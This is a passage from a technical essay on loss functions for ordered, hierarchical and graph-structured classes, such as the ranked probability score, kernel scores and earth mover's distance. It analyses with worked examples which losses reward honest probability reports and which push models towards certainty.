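The two reports tie if the case turns out moderate, but strict properness concerns the average loss over all outcomes, and the switched report's average is far worse. Any other switch also raises the expected loss, because it changes at least one cumulative probability and each change adds its square to the expected loss. The derivation by Kook and colleagues contains this squared term, so it already proves the strict version. The slip did them no harm, because they trained with cross-entropy and used the RPS only for evaluation, but it could lead someone choosing a loss to reject the RPS for no reason.

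### Other losses at the boundaries

The proof needs only one property of the squared error, which is that it is strictly proper for a yes-or-no event. Any other loss $s_j$ with that property will do, and each boundary can have its own positive weight:

$$\ell(p,k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} w_j\, s_j\bigl(P_j, \mathbb{1}[k \le j]\bigr).$$

The honest report minimises every term at once, and any other report fails to minimise at least one. If the weight on a boundary is zero, the loss is still proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't depend on how the model divides probability between the two grades on either side of that boundary. The weights also can't depend on the correct grade, or they distort the report as they did for cross-entropy.

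Developers can use the weights to set the distances between grades. With weights of 1 and 10, the step from moderate to severe is ten times as long as the step from mild to moderate, and understating the patient's risk of severe disease adds 0.064 to the loss instead of 0.0064.

They can also penalize underestimates more than overestimates. The tangent construction from the previous section turns any strictly concave curve into a strictly proper loss. If $q$ is the probability that a case lies above the boundary, the curve $q(1-q)(2-q)$ gives a loss of 2 for reporting $q=0$ when the case is above the boundary and a loss of 1 for reporting $q=1$ when it is not.

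Galdran objects that the RPS grows only linearly, so a confident error of two grades is penalized twice as much as an error of one, whereas medical graders usually square the distance. Changing the weights doesn't fix this. Under any loss of this form, the penalty for confidently reporting "mild" for a severe case equals the penalty for confidently reporting "mild" for a moderate case plus the penalty for confidently reporting "moderate" for a severe one. If each one-grade error has a penalty of 1, the two-grade error must have a penalty of 2, not the 4 that squaring would give.

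The logarithmic version uses $-\log P_j$ if the case is at or below the boundary and $-\log(1-P_j)$ if it is above. *Generalization of the Ignorance Score* (Tödter and Ahrens, 2012) developed a form of it for continuous quantities. An honest report has an expected loss of 1.27 in the flat case and 1.39 in the split case, while certainty in "moderate" has an infinite expected loss in both. Understating the patient's risk raises the expected loss by 0.084, nearly as much as under cross-entropy, so this version suits a developer who cares about small risks at the end of the scale.

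The logarithmic version penalizes gaps in the middle of the predicted distribution less than cross-entropy does. If a model reports (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the case turns out moderate, cross-entropy is infinite because the model gave that grade zero probability. The logarithmic version gives 1.39 because the model assigned probability 1/2 to the correct side of each boundary.

### Threshold networks

A developer can apply any of these losses to an ordinary softmax network by adding up its class probabilities to get the boundary probabilities. Threshold networks output the boundary probabilities directly. In the simplest design, each boundary has its own yes-or-no output, and nothing keeps the outputs consistent. Such a network might give a 40% probability that a case is worse than mild and a 50% probability that it is severe, which leaves −10% for "moderate".

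CORAL, a design that Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka proposed in 2019, removes this inconsistency. The network computes a single number $g(x)$ for each input $x$ and adds a constant $b_j$ for each boundary:

$$\Pr(\text{worse than grade } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g(x) + b_j)}}.$$

The standard CORAL loss is the logarithmic one above, so it is strictly proper. The architecture, however, limits which distributions the network can output. The odds of being worse than mild divided by the odds of being severe equal $e^{b_1 - b_2}$ for every patient. This ratio is 4 in the flat case, where the odds are 2 and 1/2, and 1 in the split case, where both odds are 1. A single CORAL network therefore cannot output the flat distribution for one patient and the split distribution for another, whatever the values of $b_1$ and $b_2$.

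If half the patients are flat cases and half are split cases, reporting (5/12, 1/6, 5/12) for every patient gives the lowest expected loss. The network then gives "moderate" a probability of 1/6 whether the true probability is 1/3 or zero, even if the two groups are easy to tell apart on the scans. A strictly proper loss can't prevent this, because training with it can only select among the reports the network is able to make. Statisticians call the same structure a proportional odds model. As Kook and colleagues describe it, a change in the input shifts the cut points between grades without changing their spacing.

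CORN, a later design from the same group, drops the restriction. Its first output $f_1$ is the probability that a case is worse than mild, and its second, $f_2$, is the probability that such a case is severe. Their product is the probability of "severe", which can never exceed $f_1$, and the network can represent any distribution over the grades.

CORN trains each output only on the cases above the previous boundary. A severe case therefore contributes $-\log f_1 - \log f_2$, which is $-\log p_3$, and a moderate case contributes $-\log f_1 - \log(1-f_2)$, which is $-\log p_2$. The total is ordinary cross-entropy, so honest probabilities remain optimal. However, the loss does not depend on distance, and the order of the grades affects only how the network learns.

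Kook and colleagues kept cross-entropy and built the order of the classes into the network, whose outputs act as cut points along a scale. On a dataset of wine ratings, their network learned faster than a softmax network and reached nearly the same lowest test loss. The speed advantage disappeared when they shuffled the order of the ratings.

### What "sensitive to distance" means

Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein gave the term an exact definition in 1970, which Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, restate. Suppose the correct grade is $k$. A report $p'$ is more distant from it than a different report $p$ if

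$$P'_j \ge P_j \ \text{ for } j < k \qquad \text{and} \qquad P'_j \le P_j \ \text{ for } j \ge k.$$

In other words, we can turn $p'$ into $p$ by moving probability towards the correct grade and never past it. A loss is sensitive to distance if, whatever the correct grade, the more distant of two reports always has the higher loss.

The RPS meets this condition because a more distant report has a larger error at one or more boundaries and a smaller error at none. The weighted versions also meet it, as long as the losses are finite, because a strictly proper loss for a yes-or-no event falls as the forecast moves towards what happened. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, construct other families that are strictly proper and sensitive to distance.

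Cross-entropy can't be sensitive to distance because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. When "mild" is correct, (1/4, 0, 3/4) is more distant than (1/4, 3/4, 0), so a distance-sensitive loss has to be higher for the first. A local loss sees 1/4 in both cases and has to be equal. The same conflict arises for every local loss with three or more classes. A developer therefore has to choose between the two properties. (With three or more classes, cross-entropy is essentially the only local loss that is strictly proper.)

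The definition leaves many pairs of reports unranked. In an example from Galdran, the correct grade is "moderate" and the reports are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.05). The second report has a larger error at the first boundary and a smaller error at the other, so neither report is more distant. The first gets the better RPS, 0.18 against 0.205, although the second gives the correct grade more probability. Galdran regards this as a hidden preference for symmetric predictions and proposes a variant, sa-RPS, which adds up the absolute errors at the boundaries and squares the total.

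The variant, sa-RPS, reverses that ranking, but it is improper. Before rescaling, the honest report in the flat case has an expected loss of 22/27, or 0.81, compared with 0.67 for certainty in "moderate". Galdran still groups sa-RPS with the proper scoring rules and reports that it outperformed the RPS on heart and retina images. In that experiment, Galdran sorted a model's predictions by score, removed the worst ones and measured how quickly the remaining predicted labels improved. A score can do well on that test and still train a model to report unwarranted certainty, so sa-RPS is a poor choice for training.

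### The dispute over football forecasts

The debate over whether a score should be sensitive to distance has mostly been about football. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton point out that the possible results of a match (home win, draw, away win) have an order. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one more goal for a draw and two for a win. Constantinou and Fenton invented five matches, each with a result and two rival forecasts, and judged which forecast was better. Of the scores they compared, only the RPS gave the better score to their preferred forecast in all five matches.

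The fifth match is the contentious one. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, examines a version in which the forecasts for home win, draw and away win are (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the home team wins. Constantinou and Fenton favour the first forecast, although it gave the actual result less probability. They imagine a gambler who bets that the home team won't lose, so what matters is the low probability of an away win. The first forecast also has the better (lower) RPS, but only by 0.195 to 0.200. Wheatcroft observes that moving three percentage points from the draw to the away win in that forecast would reverse the ranking. Tripling the weight on the first boundary would also reverse it and leave the loss just as sensitive to distance, so sensitivity to distance alone doesn't determine which forecast scores better.

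Wheatcroft's main objection is that a single result can't show which of two forecasts is better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In the first invented match, one forecast gives the home team a 100% chance of winning and the other gives it 90%, with 10% for a draw. The home team wins, and Constantinou and Fenton call the first forecast better. But if the second forecast was exactly right, the home team would still win nine times out of ten. This is a good objection to using the five matches as evidence, but not to the RPS, which gives the second forecast the lower expected loss in that case.

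The other objection is to scoring the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen. Wheatcroft argues that only the probability of the actual result should count, because a home win is almost no evidence of how likely a draw was. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls it unfair that, under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave the actual result 50% can beat one who gave it 55%. But only the logarithmic score can ignore the other probabilities and still reward honest forecasts. Without them, the Brier score becomes the squared error on the correct class alone, which failed with three classes in the previous section.

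Wheatcroft also ran two experiments, the first with the five pairs of forecasts. For each simulated match, a coin flip decided which of the two forecasts was true, and the result was drawn from that forecast. One forecaster always gave the true forecast and the other always gave the false one. Wheatcroft then measured how often each score identified the true forecaster after a given number of matches. Cross-entropy, which Wheatcroft calls the "ignorance score", did best overall. The RPS was never systematically better than the Brier score, and on the fourth pair it was clearly worse than both the Brier score and cross-entropy.

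The fourth pair shows why. Its forecasts are (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.6, 0.15, 0.25). Both give a home win the same probability, so a home win can't help identify the true forecast, and cross-entropy and the Brier score treat it as a tie. The RPS favours the first forecast by 0.04 after every home win, whichever forecast is true. On average, the 0.16 advantage it gives the second forecast after away wins makes up for this, but the extra noise means that, over a long run, the RPS needs about 60% more matches to be equally reliable.

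For the second experiment, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on more than 30,000 English league matches into probabilities, and paired each true forecast with a false one from another match. The probabilities in each pair differed on average by less than a set limit. When that limit was 0.01 or 0.025, cross-entropy identified the true forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When it was 0.05 or 0.1, the Brier score and the RPS were generally indistinguishable, and cross-entropy still tended to beat both.

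These results count less against the RPS than they seem to, because the design favours cross-entropy. Choosing the forecaster with the lower total cross-entropy means choosing the one whose forecasts made the actual results more probable. If exactly one of two forecasters is right, and each is equally likely to be, no rule picks the right one more often than this one. In the first experiment, another score could therefore beat cross-entropy only through the handling of ties in very short runs, and the second experiment is close to the same situation. Real models are all imperfect, and Wheatcroft leaves open which imperfect forecasts deserve the better score.

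Forecasters still use the RPS, and *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) describes it as the conventional score for ordered sporting results. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. Wheatcroft replies to the gambler's example that anyone who wants to bet on the home team not losing should score that combined forecast separately. The RPS already includes that score. With three results, it is the squared error of the forecast "the home team wins" plus the squared error of the forecast "the home team doesn't lose". Whether those are the right forecasts to score depends on what people will use the probabilities for. Combined forecasts like these are often the right ones in disease grading, where a doctor may treat everything worse than mild.

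## Hierarchies, graphs and other distances

The RPS scores a report at the boundaries between neighbouring grades, so it works only for classes that have an order. Species in a taxonomy and machines in a network have distances between them but no such order. For classes like these, a developer can build a loss from a table of distances, and the loss is strictly proper if the table meets one condition.

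### From a table of distances to a loss

Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between classes $i$ and $j$, the same in both directions and zero from a class to itself, and let $D$ be the table of all these distances. The obvious loss, the average-distance penalty $\sum_j p_j d_{jk}$, is improper, and properizing it doesn't make it strictly proper. The tangent construction can. It starts from the expected loss of an honest report,

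$$H(q) = \sum_{i,j} q_i q_j d_{ij} = q^\top D q,$$

which is the average distance between two independent draws from $q$. The gradient of $H$ at $p$ is $2Dp$, so the theorem's formula gives

$$\ell(p,k) = p^\top D p + 2(Dp)\cdot(e_k - p) = 2\sum_j p_j d_{jk} - \sum_{i,j} p_i p_j d_{ij}.$$

This is twice the average-distance penalty, minus the average distance between two draws from the report. The subtraction lowers the loss for a spread-out report, which removes the advantage of moving probability to the middle. The loss $\ell$ is twice the kernel score, which is the RPS when $d_{ij} = |i-j|$. In the flat case, the expected loss of the honest report stays at 8/9, while that of a report certain of "moderate" rises from 2/3 to 4/3.

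Under the kernel score, a misreport raises the expected loss by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)^\top D\,(p-q).$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change this. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are essentially the only proper losses with this symmetry. The symmetry is a drawback when rare dangers matter. Kernel scores penalize reporting no risk when the true risk is 10% exactly as much as reporting a 10% risk when there is none, whereas cross-entropy penalizes the first mistake infinitely more.

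### Which distances work

The kernel score is strictly proper, meaning that every misreport raises the expected loss, exactly when $x^\top D x$ is negative for every nonzero list of numbers $x$ that sums to zero. A table $D$ with this property is called strictly conditionally negative definite, and geometers say that the distance has "strict negative type". Equivalently, for any two different distributions, twice the average distance between a draw from one and a draw from the other exceeds the sum of the two average distances between independent draws from the same distribution.

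Every tree meets the condition. Cutting an edge of a tree splits the classes into two sides, and the distance between two classes is the total length of the edges that separate them. The kernel score is therefore

$$\sum_{\text{edges } e} \text{length}_e \,\bigl(P(S_e) - \mathbb{1}[k \in S_e]\bigr)^2,$$

where $S_e$ is one side of the cut and $P(S_e)$ is its reported probability. A line is a tree whose edges are the boundaries between grades, and there the formula is just the RPS.

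Doust and Weston (2007), in *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*, worked out how strongly trees satisfy the condition. Their result sets a minimum incentive for honesty. Moving a total probability of $t$ away from the honest report raises the expected loss by at least $t^2$ divided by the sum of $1/\text{length}_e$ over all edges. With three grades, moving 8 percentage points raises it by at least 0.0032. With 100 levels, such as years of age, the increase can be as small as 0.00006 if the model moves the probability back and forth between neighbouring levels.

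Developers can also change how fast the penalty grows with distance. Under a kernel score, the loss for confidently reporting the wrong class is the distance itself, which suggests an answer to Galdran's complaint that medical graders usually square the distance. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, for points on a line or in ordinary space of any dimension, raising distances to a power $\beta$ leaves the score strictly proper if $\beta$ is strictly between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the score becomes the squared error of the report's mean, which is the same for the split and flat distributions. With $\beta = 1.9$, a confident two-grade error is penalized 3.7 times as much as a one-grade error. But reporting the split distribution when the flat one is true then raises the expected loss by only 0.007, compared with 0.056 under the RPS.

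### A network where honesty loses

Some ordinary distances fail. Suppose a classifier has to identify which device in a small network is faulty. The network has two switches and three servers, with a cable from each switch to each server. The distance between two devices is the number of cables on the shortest path between them, so a switch and a server are 1 apart, while two switches or two servers are 2 apart.

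If each device is equally likely to be the faulty one, the honest report has an expected kernel score of 0.56. Reporting (0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16), with the two switches listed first, lowers the score to 0.5576, an improvement of 0.0024. Larger exaggerations improve it more. The optimal report is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0), with an expected score of 0.50, so training pushes a model with no information about the fault to rule out all three servers.

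The gradient check doesn't detect this, because a kernel score passes it for any table of distances. The problem is that $H$ isn't concave. Two random draws are on average 1 apart if both are switches and 4/3 apart if both are servers. These averages add up to more than twice the distance between a switch and a server, which violates the condition.

Raising the distances to a small enough power repairs the loss. Li and Weston (2009), in *Strict p-negative type of a metric space*, note that if the distances obey the triangle inequality, any finite set of classes has some positive power that works. They prove that every smaller positive power then works too. For the switches and servers, a formula from Sánchez (2011), in *On the supremal p-negative type of a finite metric space*, gives a limit of $\log_2(12/7)$, or about 0.78, so taking square roots is enough. The repair makes the loss less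 sensitive to distance, though. As the power approaches zero, all the distances approach 1 and the kernel score approaches half the Brier score.

Other distances fail only the strict version. Suppose the classes are months, and the distance is the shorter way round the calendar. A report split evenly between January and July then has a kernel score of 1.5, whichever month is correct. So does a report split between April and October, and so does one that gives every month the same probability. The loss is proper, but a model that has narrowed an event down to midwinter or midsummer gets no credit for it. (Sánchez cites a theorem that all distances among four or fewer points meet the strict condition, but four seasons on a ring are a counterexample. Sánchez's own formula gives a limit of exactly 1 for them, and the strict condition always fails at the limit.)

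A developer can test any table of distances by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, adding the mean of the whole table, and computing the eigenvalues of the result. One eigenvalue is always zero, and the kernel score is strictly proper exactly when all the others are negative. To find the limiting power, Sánchez raises every distance to a power and looks for the smallest power at which the determinant of the table is zero or the entries of its inverse sum to zero. The calculation gets slow with many classes.

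### Scores for graphs

The network example went wrong because shortest-path distance leaves out all the other routes. Hilfiker and colleagues count every route by treating each link as a one-ohm resistor and using the electrical resistance between two nodes as their distance. They call the resulting kernel score the Resistance score. Three parallel routes of two cables each connect the two switches, so the resistance between them is 2/3. It is also 2/3 between a switch and a server, and 1 between two servers. With these distances, the misreport that previously gained 0.0024 loses 0.0024.

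The Resistance score is strictly proper on every connected graph. The proof uses the graph's Laplacian $L$, a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked nodes and 0 elsewhere. Reporting $q$ while believing $p$ worsens the expected score by $(p-q)^\top L^{\dagger}(p-q)$, where $L^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. On a connected graph this is zero only if $p-q$ has the same value at every node, and that value must be zero because both distributions sum to one.

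Some familiar losses are special cases of the Resistance score. If every class is linked to every other, it is the Brier score divided by the number of classes. If the classes form a line, it is the RPS. On a tree there is only one route between two nodes, so resistance equals path length. The score also fixes the calendar example, where the penalty for reporting April or October when the truth is January or July is now 0.75. The drawback is that the graph determines the distances, so a developer who has deliberately chosen a table of penalties may be unable to reproduce it, even by adjusting the links' weights.

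Resistance may also be a poor measure on large, dense graphs, where it comes to depend almost entirely on how many links each node has. That dominant part cancels out of the score, but Hilfiker and colleagues leave open whether what remains still reflects the overall shape of the graph. For such graphs they offer the Diffusion score,

$$(p-e_k)^\top e^{-\tau L/2}\,(p-e_k).$$

It amounts to spreading both the reported probabilities and the one-hot label along the links, like heat, and then taking the Brier score between them. At $\tau = 0$ nothing spreads, and the result is the ordinary Brier score. As $\tau$ grows, the score depends more on the total probability reported for each cluster of nodes and less on how that probability is split within the cluster.

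The Diffusion score is strictly proper for any finite $\tau$, but a large $\tau$ barely penalizes some misreports. On the three-grade scale, the penalty for confusing the split case with the flat case is 0.167 at $\tau = 0$ and 0.002 at $\tau = 3$. Part of this drop occurs because the scores shrink overall as $\tau$ grows, but the penalty still falls to a twentieth of its $\tau = 0$ value when measured relative to the penalty for moving probability from one end of the scale to the other.

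Hilfiker and colleagues tried the scores on a problem where they could compute the true distribution. They simulated epidemics in a social network of 34 karate club members, starting ten million outbreaks from each member. They picked one pattern of infections and kept the 852 outbreaks that produced exactly that pattern. The starting points of those outbreaks gave them $q$. The table shows the expected scores of $q$ and of four estimates. "Error distance", a common measure in this field, is the number of steps between the most probable source and the real one.

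| Report | Error distance | Brier | Resistance | Diffusion, τ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.920 | 0.826 | 0.362 | 1.448 |
| Graph neural network | 0.920 | 0.829 | 0.364 | 1.460 |
| Handmade, uniform within clusters | 1.221 | 0.841 | 0.366 | 1.451 |
| Mean-field simulation | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.401 | 1.535 |
| Soft-margin simulation | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.434 | 2.016 |

The two simulation methods are badly overconfident, but they have the same most probable source as the true distribution, so they get the same error distance. The handmade estimate comes last on that measure even though its probabilities are much closer to the truth. The overconfidence shows up under every strictly proper score, including the Brier score, which doesn't use the network. Accounting for distance separates the two overconfident methods more clearly. The soft-margin method's excess over the true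 distribution is 1.2 times the mean-field method's under the Brier score and 1.8 times under the Resistance score. Hilfiker and colleagues chose the example to show such differences, so it isn't evidence of how often the differences matter.

### Class hierarchies

Most measures for class hierarchies are improper. The best known is the hierarchical error distance from the ImageNet contest, which is the height at which the class the model reports as most probable and the correct class first share a category. Suppose "tabby" and "tiger cat" belong to "cat", and "cat" and "dog" belong to "animal". An image has true probabilities of 0.3 for "tabby", 0.3 for "tiger cat" and 0.4 for "dog". An honest report ranks "dog" first, for an expected distance of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The dishonest report (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) ranks "tabby" first, which lowers the expected distance to 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1.

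Hilfiker and colleagues use a tree of this shape to prove that the hierarchical error distance is improper, and they list several related measures that are also improper, including the average distance of the top $K$ classes (distance@K). Such measures can be reasonable for judging a system's final answer, but the most probable class isn't always the answer with the lowest expected loss.

Hierarchical cross-entropy, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced as a training loss, does reward honest probabilities. It treats a prediction as a series of choices from the top of the tree down. The probability of "tabby" is the probability of "cat" times the probability of "tabby" given "cat", so ordinary cross-entropy is a sum of one logarithm per choice. Hierarchical cross-entropy gives less weight to the lower choices:

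$$\ell(p,k) = -\sum_{j} e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}(j)} \log \frac{P_j}{P_{\text{parent}(j)}},$$

where $j$ runs over the nodes on the path to the correct class, leaving out the root, and $P_j$ is the total probability of the classes under node $j$. The options at any one choice all have the same depth and so the same weight. Each choice therefore contributes an ordinary cross-entropy loss, multiplied by a constant, and honest probabilities minimise every one of them.

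Urbani and colleagues proved in 2024 that a broader family, $-\sum_j w_j \log P_j$, is proper when the weights are "balanced", meaning they add up to the same total on the path to every class. Hilfiker and colleagues extended the proof to show that these losses are strictly proper, as is hierarchical cross-entropy. The balance condition is equivalent to the gradient check. At the honest report, the derivative for each class is minus the sum of the weights on its path, so the derivatives are equal only if the weights are balanced. The expected loss is also strictly convex, which rules out any other optimum.

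The weights are easy to unbalance by mistake. If every node in the small tree has a weight of 1, the path to each kind of cat has a total weight of 2, but the path to "dog" has only 1. When the three classes are equally likely, the optimal report is then (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which understates the chance of a dog. Doubling the weight on "dog" makes the honest report optimal again.

Even with balanced weights, the incentive can be weak at the bottom of the tree. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a choice at depth 10 has about 1% of the weight of a choice at the top, so training gives a network little incentive to get the probabilities of two similar dog breeds right. Hierarchical cross-entropy also scores only probabilities on the most specific classes, while the Resistance score can handle probability on a category such as "some kind of dog".

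Hilfiker and colleagues compared these scores with the plain error rate for ten pretrained image classifiers, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes arranged in a tree of 1,816 nodes. The Resistance score ranked the classifiers almost exactly as the error rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Hierarchical cross-entropy agreed less closely, at 0.79. The improper distance@5 was almost uncorrelated with the error rate, at −0.07, and ranked the network with the third-lowest error rate last. A developer choosing among whole classifiers would have learned little from the Resistance score that the error rate didn't already show.

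The differences are larger for single images. For one photograph of a tabby, the image classifier ResNet-50 assigns 59% probability to "tabby" and about 70% to cats in total. Another classifier, Swin-Tiny, ranks "tiger cat" first and assigns 31% to "tabby", but about 83% to cats in total. ResNet-50 scores better under cross-entropy and the Brier score, while Swin-Tiny scores better under the Resistance score and hierarchical cross-entropy.

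The two hierarchical scores can also rank the same predictions differently. For a picture of a hot dog, one classifier gives "bagel" 76% and the correct class under 1%, while Swin-Tiny gives the correct class 17% and spreads the rest over other classes. Hierarchical cross-entropy ranks the confident "bagel" prediction as better because a bagel is close to a hot dog in the tree, while the Resistance score ranks Swin-Tiny's hedged prediction as better.

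A third image shows a dog and a moped about equally prominently, but its label records only the dog. One network assigns nearly 20% probability to mopeds and scooters, and both hierarchical scores penalise it for putting that probability so far from the correct class. If the label were equally likely to be "dog" or "moped", every score would rate this network above one that puts most of its probability on dogs.

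### Losses from optimal transport

Kernel scores can be hard to train with because their gradients vanish as a report approaches certainty, even when the report is wrong. Suppose a softmax network reports (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the case is severe. The gradient for the "severe" logit is −0.99 under cross-entropy but about −0.04 under the RPS, so the correction is about 25 times weaker.

Mensch, Blondel and Peyré (2019), in *Geometric Losses for Distributional Learning*, avoid this by replacing the softmax as well as the loss. They start from optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to move probability from one distribution to another. Moving a distribution onto itself normally has zero cost, because all the probability can stay where it is. But they add a penalty for any plan that departs from moving probability at random, so the best plan moves some probability between classes,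 at a cost that is higher when those classes are further apart. Their entropy $H$ is half the sum of this transport cost and the penalty.

When the penalty is very strong, $H$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}q^\top C q$, the expected kernel score of an honest report, where $C$ is the table of costs $c_{ij}$ between classes. When the penalty is very weak and all wrong answers have equal costs, $H$ approaches Shannon's entropy, the expected cross-entropy of an honest report, so the construction connects the two families.

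From the network's scores $z$, a "geometric softmax" computes the report as the distribution $p$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{z_i + z_j + c_{ij}}{2}\right).$$

The gradient of the matching loss with respect to the scores is the report minus the one-hot label, as with cross-entropy and the ordinary softmax, so a confidently wrong network still gets a strong correction. The loss is also convex in the scores.

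The guarantee about the report is as strong as cross-entropy's. Mensch and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, some set of scores produces it, and that the loss is minimized exactly when the report equals the target distribution. One-hot labels average to $q$, so the honest report is the only optimal one. This holds even for squared distances on a severity scale, where the kernel score is not strictly proper. A confident report of grade $j$ when $k$ is correct incurs a loss of at least $c_{jk}$, so a two-grade error can incur four times the loss of a one-grade error while the honest report remains optimal.

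However, the matrix with entries $e^{-c_{ij}/2}$ has to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Any distance that works for a kernel score meets this condition at every scale. The cable distances between switches and servers meet it at their current scale, but not if the developer halves them all.

The guarantee also covers only the output of the geometric softmax. With half the squared distance as the cost, the optimal scores in the flat case are about (−0.39, −0.05, −0.39), which the geometric softmax turns into 1/3 each. Applying the ordinary softmax to the same scores would give (0.29, 0.41, 0.29), which puts too much probability on "moderate".

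The geometric softmax typically gives some classes a probability of exactly zero, which the ordinary softmax never does. This is harmless at the optimum, because a class with a real chance of being correct gets its honest probability. But a network with limited training data may never reach the optimum, and a doctor who sees a probability of zero for "severe" cannot tell whether the risk is small or nonexistent.

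In tests with linear models on ordinal datasets, Mensch and colleagues' loss had an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.66 for ordinary logistic regression, and a mean absolute error of 0.45, against 0.44. (They describe the error as slightly better, but their table shows it as slightly worse.) These differences are far smaller than the variation between test runs, and both measures depend on the probabilities only through the predicted class. Their loss did better on the divergence it is designed to minimise, at 0.44 against 0.46. In a separate experiment on generating drawings, it required about ten times as much computation.

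## Earth mover's and expected-distance losses

The earth mover's distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein distance, is the optimal transport cost without the penalty that Mensch and colleagues added. It counts moving probability by two grades twice as much as moving it by one, which makes it an appealing loss for severity grades. But when each training label is a single answer, the loss trains the model towards certainty, however uncertain the answer really is.

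### One label, one transport plan

In general, computing an EMD means searching for the cheapest plan. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015) writes a plan as a table of how much probability moves from each class to each other class. With a one-hot label there is nothing to search for, because all the probability has to move to the correct class $k$. As Hou and colleagues show, the EMD is then

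$$EMD(p,k) = \sum_i p_i\,d_{ik},$$

where $d_{ik}$ is the distance from class $i$ to class $k$. This is the average-distance penalty that failed in the flat case. Its expected value is $\sum_i p_i c_i$, where $c_i = \sum_k q_k d_{ik}$ is the expected distance from class $i$ to the correct answer. The costs $c_i$ don't depend on the report, so the loss is linear in $p$ and the optimal report is certainty in the cheapest class.

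Suppose the true distribution is 0.4 for "mild", 0.3 for "moderate" and 0.3 for "severe". The expected distance from the true class is 0.9 for "mild", 0.7 for "moderate" and 1.1 for "severe". Reporting the true distribution has an expected loss of 0.9, while putting all the probability on "moderate" has an expected loss of 0.7. So training pulls the model towards complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 70% of the time and isn't the most likely one.

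The EMD to a one-hot label scores a report as a way of choosing an answer, but the overseer wants to read it as a statement of how likely each answer is. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that draw their answer at random from a distribution. The EMD to a one-hot label is the average error of such a classifier when it draws from the report. Drawing at random can't beat always giving the best single answer, so a model can minimize its expected loss by putting all its probability on that answer, even when it is uncertain.

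With absolute distances, the class with the lowest expected distance is the median of the true distribution, so in the flat case training pushes the model to report "moderate" with certainty. In the split case, all three classes have the same expected distance, so every report has the same expected loss and training doesn't favor any of them.

Squaring the distances makes the split case worse. The expected losses become 2, 1 and 2, so the optimal report is certainty in "moderate", which never occurs. Brehmer and Gneiting analyse the equivalent loss for continuous quantities, which is the squared error of the report's mean plus the report's variance. The optimal report under this loss has the correct mean and zero variance. With a fixed list of classes, the optimal report is certainty in the class nearest the mean.

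Higher powers of the distance favour the middle of the scale even more. If the true distribution is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the penalty is the fourth power of the distance, the expected penalty is 1.6 for "mild" and 1 for "moderate". The model then minimises its expected loss by putting all its probability on "moderate", although nine in ten patients are mild and none are moderate.

*Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving with Discrete Wasserstein Training* (2020) proves that one-hot labels allow only one transport plan and extends the loss to any increasing function of distance. It then states that the loss encourages probability on the classes next to the correct one, which is true only relative to more distant classes. When the label is "mild", probability on "moderate" increases the loss less than the same probability on "severe", but both increase it, so the loss is lowest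 when both are zero.

### What happens in training

Hou and colleagues tried training on the linear form and saw the opposite of certainty. Their networks drifted to nearly uniform predictions, which they put down to the gradient lowering the probability of every class. A softmax can't lower every probability at once, though, so there must be more to it. The gradient for the score of class $i$ is

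$$p_i\Bigl(d_{ik} - \sum_j p_j d_{jk}\Bigr).$$

Early in training, a network can't yet tell its inputs apart. If the classes are about equally common and at about the same average distance from the others, these gradients nearly cancel over the dataset. The loss is then nearly flat, much as in the split case, where no report is better than another. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what they saw.

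The gradient also shrinks when the network is confidently wrong. If the network reports (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on a severe case, the gradient for the "severe" score is about −0.02, half the size it would be under the RPS. Training on this loss may therefore stall before the network reaches the optimum, so if the network isn't overconfident after a short run, that is not evidence that the loss is sound.

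### What "squared EMD" can mean

Papers and code use "squared EMD" for at least four different losses. Only one, the sum of squared differences between cumulative probabilities (the RPS), is proper. The other three are transport with squared distances, which is linear; the square of the EMD itself, which is Galdran's sa-RPS; and a penalty on squared probabilities that Hou and colleagues add to cross-entropy.

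The table compares the first three with the plain EMD. The second column gives the loss for the report (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) when "mild" is correct, and the remaining columns give the optimal report for each of three true distributions.

| Loss | Test value | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Flat case | Split case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared cumulative differences (RPS) | 0.80 | honest | honest | honest |
| Plain EMD | 1.20 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | any report |
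| Transport with squared distances | 2.00 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Square of the EMD | 1.44 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | any report with equal probabilities at both ends |

A developer who isn't sure what a piece of code computes can feed it the test report. Dividing the result by the loss for certainty in "moderate", which is 1 for all four, cancels any rescaling. (Code that expects logits needs the logarithms of the three probabilities.)

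Squaring the EMD makes the prediction that minimizes the loss a little less extreme, but for the first distribution that prediction still gives severe disease zero probability when its true chance is 30%.

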